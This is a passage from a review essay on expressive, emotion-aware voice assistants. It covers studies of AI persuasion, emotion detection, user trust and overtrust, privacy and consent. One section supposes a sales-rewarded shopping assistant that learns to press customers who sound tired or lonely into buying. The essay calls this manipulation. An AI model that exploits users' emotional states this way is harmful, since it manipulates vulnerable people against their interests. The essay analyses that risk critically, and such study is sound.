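But facts may matter less when the aim is to get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots ask people in the UK to sign real petitions. Instructing the chatbot to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. It still raised signing by 16 percentage points, compared with 24 for an instruction that combined all the techniques. All eight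 techniques worked without a voice, so sceptics can still say that words persuade, but they should give up the stronger claim that facts always do.

Another valid objection is that text experiments can't measure the effect of a voice. The text format also weakens the comparison with human experts, because canvassers who work face to face had to type. The AI may have beaten them partly because typing put them at a disadvantage. The text experiments do show that an AI can be very persuasive without a voice. To find out how much a voice adds, researchers have to vary it, as some have done.

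Buying, dating and fraud may also work differently. Sceptics can reasonably reply that a buyer comparing two washing machines wants facts about them. That reply is weaker for dating, where people are often deciding whether they like someone, and Santoro and Broockman's canvassers made a better impression when they listened well.

This view is weakest for fraud. Someone who gets a call from a "grandson" in a police cell mainly has to decide whether the call is real, and delivery seems to matter more for that judgment. Wittenberg and colleagues found that video made people more likely to believe that an event had happened, by 0.26 to 0.28 standard deviations, about three times its effect on attitudes. Their clips were genuine, so they didn't test whether fakes are equally convincing. The caller may still need a good story, but the story would probably fool fewer people if it came in a text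 from an unknown number.

The last objection is that a voice may matter by keeping people in the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message from the same model, so anything that keeps people talking could add to persuasion without making any one sentence more convincing. Simon thinks that one obstacle to AI persuasion is getting people's attention. David Rand, who worked on the video study, similarly said in MIT News' *Is watching believing?* that video may catch people's attention as they scroll, and so reach more of them, even if it isn't inherently more persuasive.

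A recent field experiment shows how much exposure matters. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use in everyday life. For some, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

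The hidden campaign failed mostly because basic income seldom came up. Velez and colleagues paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week and added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot, but 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw it mention the subject. This gives sceptics a partial reply, because people can talk to an assistant a great deal without giving it a chance to argue for anything. An expressive voice that doubled the time they spent chatting about recipes and holidays would hardly affect their politics. With a shopping assistant, however, the product comes up in every conversation. If a pleasant voice keeps a customer there for ten minutes instead of two, the assistant has time to mention many more of the product's advantages.

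## The view that hearing and showing emotion helps users

Supporters of emotion-aware voice interfaces think an assistant can help people better if it notices and responds to how they sound. Someone who casually asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets is probably planning ahead, but someone who sounds frightened may already have taken both, and a good pharmacist would check that first. An assistant that receives only a transcript can't hear the difference, so it has no reason to check.

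On this view, a user's emotions are information the system can use to decide what to say. Detecting fear, for example, could change what the answer should be, whereas a warm tone might only make the answer nicer to hear.

### Affective computing

Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set out the idea in a report called *Affective Computing* (1995) and then in a book with the same title. Affective computing is computing that relates to, arises from or deliberately influences emotion. When Picard (1999), in *Affective Computing for HCI*, listed her group's four aims, reducing users' frustration came first. (HCI stands for human-computer interaction.)

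Frustration with computers was common. In *Toward computers that recognize and respond to user emotion* (2000), Picard cited a survey of 1,250 people in the UK who worked with computers. Four out of five had seen colleagues hurl abuse at their PCs, and a quarter of users under 25 admitted kicking theirs.

Picard compared computers with a person who starts helping you at a bad time. If you frown and then glare, a sensible person stops and remembers not to do it again. A computer carries on, which makes it seem annoying and rather stupid. If it could detect the glare, it could stop, or at least report to its designers which feature had caused the glare.

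Users can give this information by pressing a button, which leaves them in control but makes them stop what they are doing. Picard described earlier studies in which people in a classroom had a button for telling the professor they were confused. They forgot to press it because they were busy trying to understand whatever had confused them. Tone of voice avoids this problem because it comes with the question and takes no extra effort.

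### The adaptive loop

An emotion-adaptive voice interface records the user's voice, estimates their emotional state, then chooses and speaks a response. The user's reply starts the cycle again. *Sympatheia* (Dindar, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that shows how each step can work.

Their system uses a speech-to-speech model, so it can respond to the user's tone without naming an emotion. But developers can also attach a separate program that estimates the user's emotion from their face, heartbeat or brain activity. This program outputs two numbers between −1 and 1, one for valence and one for arousal, and the system adds them to the model's written instructions.

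Such programs usually produce a probability for each of several named emotions. To turn these into a single estimate, Dindar and colleagues give each emotion a fixed position on the two scales and take a weighted average:

estimate = sum of (probability of each emotion × position of that emotion)

Suppose sadness has a valence of −0.8 and an arousal of −0.4, while anger has −0.6 and 0.8 (invented values). If the program assigns a 75% probability to sadness and 25% to anger, the weighted average is a valence of −0.75 and an arousal of −0.1. That describes someone who is unhappy but neither calm nor agitated, which doesn't fit a sad person or an angry one very well. Dindar and colleagues say that the average preserves uncertainty. However, a reader can't tell from the two numbers alone whether the program split the probability between two emotions or assigned most of it to one in the middle.

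The assistant must then choose a response, and copying the user's emotion is often a bad choice. Dindar and colleagues trained their model on about 18,000 synthetic exchanges in which the assistant gently reassures sad users and acknowledges the feelings of angry ones. People seem to do something similar. *Advancing User-Voice Interaction* (2025) reports that people asked to respond to an emotionally expressive assistant mostly gave neutral or positive responses, particularly when the assistant expressed a negative emotion.

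The system then speaks its response, and both the words and the tone can reflect its estimate of the user's emotion. When the user replies, the system estimates their emotion again, but the new recording partly reflects the assistant's effect on them. In *Beyond Words* (2026), 49 people rated their mood after using three voice assistants. The average rating was 5.22 for one assistant and 3.84 and 3.82 for the other two.

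A system could count its last response as a success if the user now sounds happier. But this feedback loop needs a target, and its steps would be the same whether the developer aimed for a calmer user, a solved problem, a longer call or a sale.

### A computer that apologised

Klein, Moon and Picard (1999), in *This Computer Responds to User Frustration*, tested whether expressions of sympathy from a computer could relieve frustration that a computer had caused. They had 70 people play a new web game for five minutes, with a chance to win $100. For half of the players, the game kept freezing while the clock kept running.

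The computer then asked the players about the game in one of three ways. One version ignored their feelings, and another let them describe any problems and say how they felt. The third asked how frustrated they were and responded with sympathy, such as "That must feel lousy." It also checked whether it had understood them and apologised for its part in the experience.

Everyone then played a version that didn't freeze. They had to play for three minutes and could continue for up to 20, but the researchers had made the game boring and offered nothing for staying. They reasoned that people who were still annoyed with the game would leave early. Players who had received sympathy stayed significantly longer than players in either other group. Letting people vent worked no better than ignoring their feelings, so the sympathetic response seems to have made the difference.

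The evidence that the sympathy worked by relieving frustration is weaker. Players whose game had never frozen also stayed longer after receiving sympathy, and the effect was not significantly larger among those whose game had frozen. Each group had only 11 or 12 people, so the experiment could easily have missed such a difference. But the players may instead have been returning a kindness, much as people in Nass's experiments were polite to computers.

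Klein and colleagues' experiment also took place entirely in text, and participants told the computer how frustrated they were. It therefore provides evidence for responding to emotion, but not for detecting it.

### A car voice that matched the driver

A later experiment used a voice and kept its words constant. Jonsson, Nass and colleagues (2005), in *Matching In-Car Voice with Driver State*, showed 40 adults about five minutes of film and television clips. Half saw happy clips, and half saw sad or disturbing ones. They then drove in a PlayStation 2 racing game with pedals and a steering wheel while a recorded "virtual passenger" called Chris made 36 remarks, such as asking whether the lanes were a little too narrow. Half of each group heard an energetic, happy voice, and the other half heard a subdued, sad one.

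Drivers whose mood matched the voice had fewer than half as many accidents, on average, as those whose mood didn't. They also felt more alert and talked to Chris more. Upset drivers did better with the subdued voice, so a car voice that always sounds cheerful may suit them poorly.

The evidence that matching the voice to the driver's mood halves accidents is weak. The study had only ten drivers for each combination of mood and voice, and the result for accidents was of borderline statistical significance. Matched drivers were also not significantly faster at honking when they heard a horn, which was the researchers' test of attention. And crashing in a video game has no real consequences, so people may drive differently in a real car.

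This experiment didn't involve detection either, because the researchers created the moods and assigned the voices. Jonsson and colleagues concluded that a car should detect the driver's emotion and adapt to it. But they warned that the car's voice would seem manic if it changed with every passing feeling, so the car should also take account of longer-term moods.

*ChatGPT on the Road* (2025) describes two other studies of drivers. In one, researchers made 60 participants angry or sad, and the participants preferred empathetic speech to visual feedback such as ambient lighting. In the other, with 20 participants, speech that mirrored the driver's anger increased alertness. So even if reassurance is kinder to an angry driver, it may not always be the safer response.

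### What recent systems have achieved

In the past two years, researchers have tested systems that do detect emotion. Jeong, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Mood Behind Words*, had 30 students read 12 short sentences to an avatar in virtual reality while acting happy, sad or angry. The words of most sentences gave no clue to the emotion. One version of the avatar received only a transcript. The other also received an emotion label from software that analysed the student's tone.

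Of the 30 students, 28 said that they would prefer to use the version with emotion labels. They felt more rapport with it, thought its dialogue was better and found it more useful, although they rated the other version as more attractive and interesting. This is a strong preference for a system that often misread them. Its software recognised over 90% of the happy and sad deliveries but only 19% of the angry ones. (How well software can recognise emotion outside a laboratory is a separate question.)

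However, the comparison may overstate the benefit of detecting emotion. The avatar with labels gave explicitly sympathetic replies, while the one without them often didn't. The students might have liked those replies even if the avatar had ignored their tone, and a third avatar that offered sympathy at random would have helped test this. Since the students were acting, the experiment also can't show whether the avatar would comfort someone who was really upset.

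Dindar and colleagues asked listeners to rate how well the emotion of a spoken reply suited the situation. Their system scored 3.86 out of 5, compared with 3.32 for the next best system and 2.23 for the model they had built it from. But when an AI judge scored replies to users who already sounded emotional, the system barely beat Qwen3-Omni, a general speech model, by 4.74 to 4.69. On neutral-sounding questions the gap was 4.37 to 2.59. General models may already respond well to obvious emotion, so a separate estimate is probably most useful when the voice gives little away. (The judge was itself a version of Qwen3-Omni, which may have narrowed the gap.)

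There is less evidence that adapting to emotion helps people get things done. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) asked people whether a system had given them all the information they needed. A version that modelled their emotions did better than a simpler one, and people felt better after using it. But the conversations were apparently typed. The better version had also received extra training through reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards), so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from modelling emotion.

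Competence also seems to matter more than warmth. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), raising a language model's competence from the lowest level to a medium one reduced users' frustration by 1.95 points, while the same change in warmth reduced it by 0.67. Someone whose payment has disappeared, for example, would presumably rather get the money back than receive sympathy. But tone is still useful, because hearing the fear in a question about ibuprofen is part of answering it competently.

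These results mostly show what people liked, not whether they trusted the system. Jeong and colleagues didn't measure trust, and Dindar and colleagues' ratings measure how suitable a reply sounds. *Voice Agents* (2026), a review of the field, points out that perceived empathy doesn't prove that a system understands emotion, and that ratings from short sessions don't predict long-term relationships. It argues that researchers should measure trust separately and over time.

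### Who is supposed to benefit

Supporters see the most value in conversations where a misjudged response could do harm, such as calls to a mental health helpline. In *Perception of Empathy in Mental Health Care Through Voice-Based Conversational Agent Prototypes* (2025), Sanjeewa, Iyer and colleagues suggest that empathetic voice systems could make up for staff shortages, for example by assessing how urgently callers need help. They made nine synthetic female voices with low, medium or high empathy and had 306 Australian psychology students listen to the voices answer a staged helpline caller.

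The students rated the high-empathy voices as more empathetic than the low-empathy ones, but they couldn't reliably distinguish the medium voices from either. Which voice they heard explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, while differences between the students explained 46% on one scale and 63% on the other. A voice that sounds caring to one caller may therefore not sound caring to another. Supporters could use this to argue for adapting the voice to each caller, but the students weren't in distress, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of the voices would help someone who was.

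Distressed customers also call banks. Efthymiou, Mari and colleagues (2026) asked 394 people to play customers calling a bank's voice assistant about a missing $500 transfer. The assistant used a Hume AI product that detects emotional expression in a caller's voice and adapts its own speech. A caller in that position might benefit if the assistant detected panic and began by explaining what would happen to the money.

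*MOON Framework* proposes a voice for older adults that adjusts its tone, rhythm and speed to build familiarity and confidence. The proposal is not evidence that older people benefit from such a voice.

In tutoring, a system could notice that a student is confused and explain the point again more simply. *Designing Adaptive Affective Chatbots for Online Learning* (2026) found that 88% of participants preferred a chatbot that adapted in this way over one that didn't. They rated the changes to explanations 4.24 out of 5 and the empathetic or motivating tone 4.16, but disagreed more about the tone. These opinions don't show whether the students learnt more.

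The claim that this technology helps disabled users is more contested. Picard's group worked on tools to help autistic children recognise emotions, and other researchers later proposed an "emotional hearing aid". Edward Kang, who studies speech emotion recognition at New York University, doubts that such users have gained much. In NYU Steinhardt's *Alexa, Am I Happy?*, Kang borrows a colleague's phrase, "assistive pretext", for using disability as a step towards more profitable markets. The example is Moxie, a toy robot that its makers first developed for children with developmental and behavioural disorders and now sell as a learning companion for all children. Kang also warns that emotion recognition may work poorly for autistic people, whom its developers promised to help, because they can express feelings in ways it doesn't recognise.

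### Finding the moment when someone will give in

A system that can learn when to comfort someone can also learn when to sell them something. For example, a developer might reward a shopping assistant for sales. When a customer hesitates over the price, the assistant might try sympathy, then urgency, then a discount, and use the customer's voice to judge which is working. Over millions of calls, it could learn that people who sound tired agree sooner and that people who sound lonely stay on the line, and it could exploit both without anyone telling it to.

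This would be manipulation even if everything the assistant said were true, because the sale would depend on catching the customer at a weak moment. Human salespeople do this too, but they talk to one customer at a time, and some would be ashamed to pressure a person in tears.

Klein and colleagues' experiment supports this objection. After a few sympathetic sentences, people spent longer on a game that the researchers had deliberately made boring. The researchers interpreted this as relief from frustration, but a games company could see it as a cheap way to keep people playing. The longer version of the paper discusses possible misuse.

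Picard admitted in 2000 that computers could manipulate customers' feelings. A visitor from a large computer company had told her that customers who had problems and received good support were more likely to buy the brand again than customers who had no problems. She found this disturbing, partly because companies were already rushing out faulty products.

But Picard doubted that the trick would work repeatedly. If an agent kept sympathising and never solved anything, customers would soon notice. She made an exception for a program that acted as a friend, since people value a friend's support even when it doesn't solve their problem. She didn't expect such programs to be ready soon, but companies now sell them. Her reply is also weak for decisions that people make only once. Someone who takes out a bad loan because an assistant caught them at a low point still has to repay it, even if they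 learn from the experience.

Researchers have already written the kind of instructions that critics fear, though for harmless reasons. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues, 2026), 20 people aged 22 to 90 talked to a humanoid robot about topics such as nature and animals. The researchers told the robot to play a role, such as a friend or psychologist, and to evoke a particular emotion without naming it. In the first round, the robot was told to evoke disgust in five people and anger in three.

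Those instructions could easily be changed to target "urgency" instead of "disgust", but the robot had limited control over people's feelings. Dragut and colleagues conclude that such agents can evoke specific emotions, yet after the first conversation the state people reported most often was attention, which hadn't been a target. The robot analysed faces and words, but not tone of voice. None of these experiments had a system wait until someone sounded vulnerable and then ask for something, so they don't show how well that would work.

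### How people react to emotion tracking

Monitoring someone's emotions may reduce trust even if the developer means well. When Picard's group asked nine users of a software package how they wanted to give emotional feedback, five wanted a button and four wanted something to hit or squeeze. Only one chose a microphone to monitor vocal stress, and nobody chose a camera.

According to the University of Michigan School of Information, a much larger US survey also found widespread discomfort with emotion recognition in health care, workplaces, cars and children's toys, which are many of the places where developers hope it will help. Respondents were somewhat more comfortable with software that detects happiness or surprise. Members of minorities and people with disabilities were significantly less comfortable than others.

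More accurate software might not solve the problem. According to *Towards Accounting for the Human in Emotion Recognition Technologies*, people found even accurate inferences uncomfortable and saw them as a threat to their agency. Someone who says "I'm fine" in a shaky voice may have decided not to discuss what is wrong. An assistant that responds to the shakiness overrides that decision, especially when it has inferred the emotion correctly.

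These findings seem to conflict with Jeong and colleagues' experiment, in which nearly all the students preferred the avatar that analysed their tone. But the survey respondents were judging a description of the technology, while the students had just used it and had disclosed only emotions they were acting. People may dislike the idea of being monitored and still enjoy talking to a system that monitors them.

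An empathetic manner may even make people worry less about their data. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), some participants raised concerns about oversharing before anyone had mentioned privacy, but others expected an empathetic chatbot to protect their information better, and a few thought telling it things was less risky. They assumed developers who built a caring chatbot would also take care of users' data. That is a poor inference, because a developer can make a chatbot sound kind without changing how the company stores conversations.

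### Consent, local processing and limits on purpose

Picard wanted to address these concerns by giving users control. She expected the technology to succeed best when it served users' needs and let them decide how it worked, and she thought it good that people could hide their feelings with a poker face. A system can also show people its estimate and let them correct it, as Klein and colleagues' computer did with the question "Is that about right?" Users seem to value this. In the tutoring study, participants rated the chatbot's transparency at 4.56 and their sense of control at 4.52, higher than either of its adaptive features.

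Consent works best when people choose an assistant and can easily switch the feature off. It means less to a customer whose bank offers no other way to report a missing payment, or to an employee who fears that refusing will look suspicious. Kang would rather companies left emotion recognition out of consumer products, and would accept it at most as an optional feature for low-stakes uses such as self-monitoring apps.

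Another possible safeguard is to process the voice on the user's own device, though this would protect people from surveillance much better than from manipulation. If neither the recording nor the estimate of the user's emotion left the phone, a company couldn't build a history of someone's moods or pass it to an insurer. But software on the phone could respond to that estimate just as well as software on a server, so a shopping assistant could still press harder when its user sounded tired.

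Limits on purpose address manipulation more directly. *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare* found that workers and patients generally judged such inferences unfavourably, but that the purpose made a difference. It recommends "inference minimization", which would mean inferring no more about people's emotions than necessary. The danger at work is that one estimate can serve many purposes. An article from the University of Michigan School of Information on emotion tracking at work describes patent applications that promised to support employees' well-being and also to help employers decide whom to promote or fire. An employee might welcome the support but would have good reason to hide their distress if the same estimate could cost them their job. (European Union law restricts some of these uses.)

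A sensible limit might let a voice assistant respond to a frightened tone by asking whether the user has already taken the tablets, but not by changing a price or the timing of an offer. This would be difficult to enforce in a speech-to-speech model that never produces an explicit estimate of emotion, because the user's tone can influence the model's words without there being a label such as "tired" for a developer to delete. An inspector could instead test the system by playing it the same request many times in a tired voice and a cheerful one, and comparing what it tries to sell.

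## Does an expressive voice raise trust, and is the trust deserved?

The three views make different predictions about trust. People who think a humanlike voice lowers listeners' guard expect an expressive assistant to gain trust whether or not its answers are right. Supporters also expect trust to rise, but they think the assistant will deserve it. Sceptics expect the same words to earn about the same trust in any voice. Researchers can test the sceptics' prediction by changing only the voice. To decide between the other two, they also have to vary whether the assistant is right, which few have done.

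### Cheerful voices and flat ones

Some of the best evidence that a pleasant voice earns undeserved trust comes from *If your device could smile* (2020), which used an investment game. Players decided how much money to hand to a virtual agent, which behaved either fairly, by returning a generous share, or unfairly, by keeping most of it. People trusted the agent more when they could hear a smile in its voice, even if it was unfair, and this continued as they learnt how it behaved.

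But people may hand over money without believing that their partner is dependable. *The Effect of Audio-Visual Smiles on Social Influence* (Torre, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) suggests that a smile before a partner's move may keep people hoping that the partner will cooperate next time.

Their own experiments tested advice instead. Visitors to a Dublin museum imagined that they had crash-landed on the moon and ranked six objects, such as a rope and a tank of milk, by how useful each would be for survival. A virtual character argued for a different order, and the visitors then ranked the objects again. An actor had recorded the character's lines in both a neutral and a smiling voice, and the researchers paired each voice with a neutral or smiling face.

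The character's expression made no overall difference to how far 597 visitors moved towards its ranking. Another 78 visitors heard the character without seeing it, and the smiling voice had no overall effect on them either. They followed the neutral voice more on the object they had ranked fifth, but the researchers made so many comparisons that this could be chance. The visitors' ratings didn't match their behaviour very well. Those who saw and heard the character rated it most trustworthy when it had a smiling face and a neutral voice.

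A cheerful voice may be wrong for a moon crash, where it can sound like mockery. The two tasks also call for different kinds of trust, since an investor depends on a partner's kindness and someone taking advice depends on the adviser being right. In the larger museum experiment, visitors followed the character more if they thought it was intelligent and knowledgeable. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found something similar when it varied a chatbot's warmth. In every condition, between 38% and 44% of participants switched from approval to rejection after talking to the chatbot. Of the kinds of trust measured, only trust in the chatbot's competence predicted how much people relied on it, though people who knew more about AI also relied on it more. So a smiling voice could convince someone that an assistant means well without making them more likely to take its advice about ibuprofen.

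Pias, Freel and colleagues (2024), in *Building Trust Through Voice*, asked 335 people to imagine checking product reviews with a voice assistant. Each person heard about 15 seconds of synthetic speech. Positive reviews came in a happy or a neutral tone, and negative reviews in a sad or frustrated tone or a neutral one. People found the neutral voice as attractive as the happy one, and both more attractive than the sad or frustrated one. Those who found the voice more attractive also rated the assistant as more trustworthy.

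The same people rated attractiveness and trustworthiness, so a generally favourable impression could explain why the two ratings were correlated. Some participants said a flat voice could be trusted because it seemed factual and unbiased. A developer who makes an assistant sound enthusiastic about a product may therefore lose the trust of customers who want an impartial opinion.

Zhang's 2023 master's thesis, *How Emotional Expressiveness Affects Trust Formation in a Conversational Decision Support System*, tested an expressive voice separately from expressive words. In the study, 151 people used an assistant to find a house that met a list of requirements. Some versions spoke with a wider range of pitch, some used words such as "incredible" and "wonderful", and some did both. Two other versions communicated in text. Zhang found no significant effect on trust from the voice, the words or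 the use of speech rather than text.

Sceptics shouldn't make too much of this result, because the study was small. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, an experiment that compares two groups needs roughly this many people:

people per group = 16 ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

Zhang's comparison of expressive and flat voices had about 50 people per group, so it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.57 standard deviations or more. In Van Zant and Berger's first three experiments, human speakers who tried to sound persuasive had effects of 0.15 to 0.28. An experiment would need about 400 people per group to detect an effect of 0.2. The larger museum experiment had roughly 150 people for each combination of voice and face, so its null result is more informative, but it could still have missed a small effect.

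None of these voices adapted to the listener. The review *How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?* cites research that links trustworthiness to vocal entrainment, or changing one's voice to sound more like the other person's. A voice that adjusts to a worried caller might therefore gain more trust than one cheerful with everyone.

### Knowing that the voice is artificial

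ChatGPT users know they are talking to software, and that knowledge may matter more than the software's tone. *When Machines Speak with Feeling* (Fan and Liu, 2025) tested both factors in two studies at a Chinese university.

The first study checked whether synthetic speech conveys emotion. Two trained speakers recorded 20 neutral Mandarin sentences, such as "The package will arrive today", in happy, sad, angry, fearful and neutral tones. The researchers produced the same set with the synthesiser Seed-TTS. Thirty-eight listeners chose the right emotion for 79.82% of the human clips and 72.65% of the synthetic ones; guessing would have given 20%. The synthetic voice did worst with fear (61%, against 69% for the humans) and was also well behind with sadness (70% against 82%). The synthetic voice could therefore convey most emotions, but was less convincing with some of the quieter ones that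 a sympathetic assistant might need.

Listeners rated the synthetic emotions just as intense as the human ones but much less natural, at about 4.0 out of 7 compared with 5.5. Jitter and shimmer, tiny irregularities in a voice's pitch and loudness, seem to explain part of the difference, since clips with more of them sounded more natural.

In the second study, 53 new participants heard clips from both sources in short scenarios, such as a colleague giving feedback or a stranger asking for a donation. Fan and Liu told half of them that every clip was human and the other half that every clip was AI. Those who believed they were hearing a human rated the speaker 1.16 points higher on a seven-point trust scale. They also rated their willingness to follow advice about 15 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100, and were more willing to donate.

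Tone mattered less. Participants trusted angry speakers somewhat less than happy or neutral ones, but tone had no significant effect on whether they would follow advice. The result for anger is hard to interpret because the scenarios differed between tones, so participants may have distrusted angry speakers for criticising their work rather than for their tone.

This result limits what Nass and Moon's theory of social habits can explain. If people responded to a voice purely out of habit, it should hardly matter whether they thought it was human. But Fan and Liu compared people who believed a voice was human with people who believed it was artificial, and didn't test whether repeated reminders would make people who already know they are using ChatGPT more cautious. The advice and donations were also hypothetical, so participants risked nothing by saying yes.

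### Voice against text

Adding a voice to text can make the text seem more accurate. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues had 2,165 Americans ask a simulated AI system 20 set questions. Everyone read the answers, and half also heard a synthetic voice speak them. Most of the researchers worked at Google, which sells voice assistants.

People who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate and the system as slightly more humanlike (by less than one point on a scale that goes up to 25). But the voice had no detectable effect on how trustworthy they found the system overall, how risky they thought a wrong answer would be, or whether they said they would check the answers elsewhere. The increase in rated accuracy was smaller for questions about medication, and these were also among the answers that people were most inclined to check. That is mildly reassuring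 for the person asking about ibuprofen, although people who say they would check an answer may not do so.

Smaller studies don't show a consistent advantage for voice:

- Schroeder and Schroeder (2018), in *Trusting in Machines*, had 304 people near a university campus try a chatbot called Cleverbot on a phone. They measured trust by how many of 12 kinds of access or personal information people would give it. Those who heard its answers trusted it no more than those who read them, and found it no more humanlike. (Whether people themselves spoke or typed did make a difference, which is a matter of disclosure.)
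- Tessitore and colleagues compared typing to ChatGPT with speaking to it. People who spoke gave higher ratings on a question about trust in technological systems generally, by 0.59 standard deviations. They didn't find ChatGPT significantly more truthful or useful, or have fewer doubts about its accuracy.
- Sun and colleagues (2024) had people look up health information from a language model through text, speech or an embodied character. Participants trusted the information most when it came as text.

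The Cleverbot result is surprising because in Juliana Schroeder's earlier experiments, hearing a text made people more likely to think a human wrote it. She and her co-author had predicted that the chatbot's voice would have a similar effect. It may have failed to do so because Cleverbot used the phone's standard voice. In the earlier work, an actor's reading made a text seem more human when it sounded thoughtful and varied in intonation. A current voice model might therefore do better than Cleverbot.

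Tessitore and colleagues' positive result is weak evidence. Their questionnaire had nine questions, and if the questions were independent and there were no real differences, there would still be a 37% chance of at least one significant result. The result would also fail the usual correction for asking nine questions.

A survey of everyday users also gives little support to the idea that voice makes AI more believable. Klein and Utz (2026), in *Tool or Social Actor?*, questioned 618 users of conversational AI, of whom 485 remained by the fourth round. Whether people saw AI as a tool or as a social actor affected how credible they found it, partly through how much they enjoyed using it and how intelligent it seemed. Whether they mainly typed or spoke had no such indirect effect. Klein and Utz also found no evidence that these processes unfolded over time within the same person. But users chose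 whether to speak or type, and a voice could affect credibility in ways the survey didn't measure.

### Mistakes that people hear and mistakes that they read

Even if a voice doesn't make people more trusting in general, it might make them worse at noticing errors. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two experiments with 1,222 people. Participants received short answers to general questions, such as how many bones the human body has. Some read the answers as an encyclopedia article, some watched a chatbot type them out, and some watched a video of an Alexa speaker saying them. The wording was the same in all three formats.

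Half of the answers contained mistakes. Some of those answers contradicted themselves, so people could notice the mistakes without knowing the subject. One, for example, advised people who meet a wolf to make loud noises so that it would not notice them.

In both experiments, people rated accurate answers as more credible than inaccurate ones, but the difference was smaller when they heard the answers than when they read them in the encyclopedia. This comes closer to testing whether trust is deserved than the previous comparisons do, because the researchers knew which answers were wrong.

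The voice may not have been the main cause, though. In the first experiment, listeners were worse at telling accurate from inaccurate information than people who watched the chatbot type its answers. In the second, the two groups did about equally badly, and the chatbot group did worse than the encyclopedia readers. Anderl and colleagues think that listeners struggled because they can't easily reread a suspicious sentence, and that people may lower their standards when information seems to come from a conversation.

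Their participants' general ratings also conflicted with their judgments of individual answers. They rated online encyclopedias as more trustworthy than voice assistants or chatbots, yet believed the same information more when it came from an assistant. Someone who says they don't really trust Alexa may therefore still miss its mistakes.

The experiments show that listening can make errors harder to catch, but they used a plain Alexa voice, so they don't show whether a laugh or a sympathetic tone makes errors even harder to catch. Participants also only watched someone else's exchange, whereas a real user could ask the assistant to repeat itself or point out that the advice about the wolf makes no sense.

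### Feeling comfortable

Two recent pieces of evidence support the claim that an expressive voice makes people careless, but both need some qualification. The first is a survey of 277 voice assistant users by Andrew Chen and colleagues at the University of Kansas. KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (2026) reports that people who found their assistant more humanlike enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less of a security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. Humanlike qualities had no direct link to lower perceived risk. The connection was mainly through enjoyment, and it was stronger the more comfortable people felt.

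Chen's explanation is that users can't easily inspect what is behind an assistant, so they judge it by how it makes them feel. That is plausible, but a survey can't show that the voice caused the comfort. People who worry little about security may enjoy their assistants more, and people who enjoy them may come to describe them as humanlike. Cohn and colleagues' experiment shows the risk of inferring cause from such correlations. Participants who found the system more humanlike trusted it more, and adding a voice made it seem more humanlike, but the voice didn't detectably raise overall trust.

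The survey also compared people's perceptions with each other, not with the actual security of their devices. A user who believes that Alexa sends every dinner conversation to Amazon, and then becomes a little less worried, may have become more accurate. Believing that an assistant is secure is also different from believing that its answers are correct.

The second study did involve incorrect answers, but it tested the style of a text chatbot, not a voice. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant submitted a prompt and received false information in a more or less conversational style. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that people found the more conversational version more credible, even when it made absurd claims, such as that ginger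 can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

If friendly wording can do this, a friendly voice might too, but that is only a reasonable guess, because conversational text can seem tailored to the person's question and a voice doesn't change the content. Every participant received false information, so the study also can't show whether the conversational style made people worse at telling true from false. It might also have made them believe true statements more.

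Liao and Sundar also tested ways to make people check the answer. A small warning icon did not lower trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to verify the answer, and nearly half of participants did so when they had the choice. A spoken "I can make mistakes" at the start of a call is much like the icon, so it may not do much either. Offering to send the source to the user's phone would probably help more.

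### Why high ratings don't show overtrust

Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time. People who hear it in a flat voice expect it to be right 70% of the time, and people who hear it in an expressive voice expect 85%. The expressive voice has raised trust and brought it closer to the assistant's actual accuracy. If the assistant were right only 60% of the time, the same increase would make people overtrust it even more. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from a questionnaire on which average trust is 5.5 out of 7 for the expressive voice and 5 for the flat one.

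*The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect AI predictions and underreliance as rejecting correct ones, and argues that both can do harm. A frightened patient who needs hospital care could miss it either by ignoring correct advice to go or by following incorrect advice to stay at home.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured both kinds of error. It compared interfaces for AI advice that was correct in 75% of cases, but the interfaces didn't differ in how expressive a voice was. The last two rows of the table estimate how many decisions people would get right if the AI were right 75% or 25% of the time and people followed right and wrong advice as often as they did in the study. The same calculation would work for comparing voices that differ in expressiveness.

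| | Plainer interface | Richer interface |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Followed wrong advice | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Difference | 11.6 points | 12.8 points |
| Right decisions if the AI is right 75% of the time | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| Right decisions if the AI is right 25% of the time | 49.8% | 45.9% |

The richer interface made people follow the AI more often but hardly helped them tell good advice from bad. Relying on the AI more would improve their decisions if it was usually right and worsen them if it was usually wrong. The same would be true of an expressive voice that increased reliance in this way.

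This also assumes that all mistakes are equally serious. Wrongly ignoring a restaurant recommendation does little harm, but wrongly taking a drug can be dangerous. For medical questions, the harm from people following slightly more wrong answers could outweigh the benefit of a larger rise in the right answers they follow.

### An experiment that would test for overtrust

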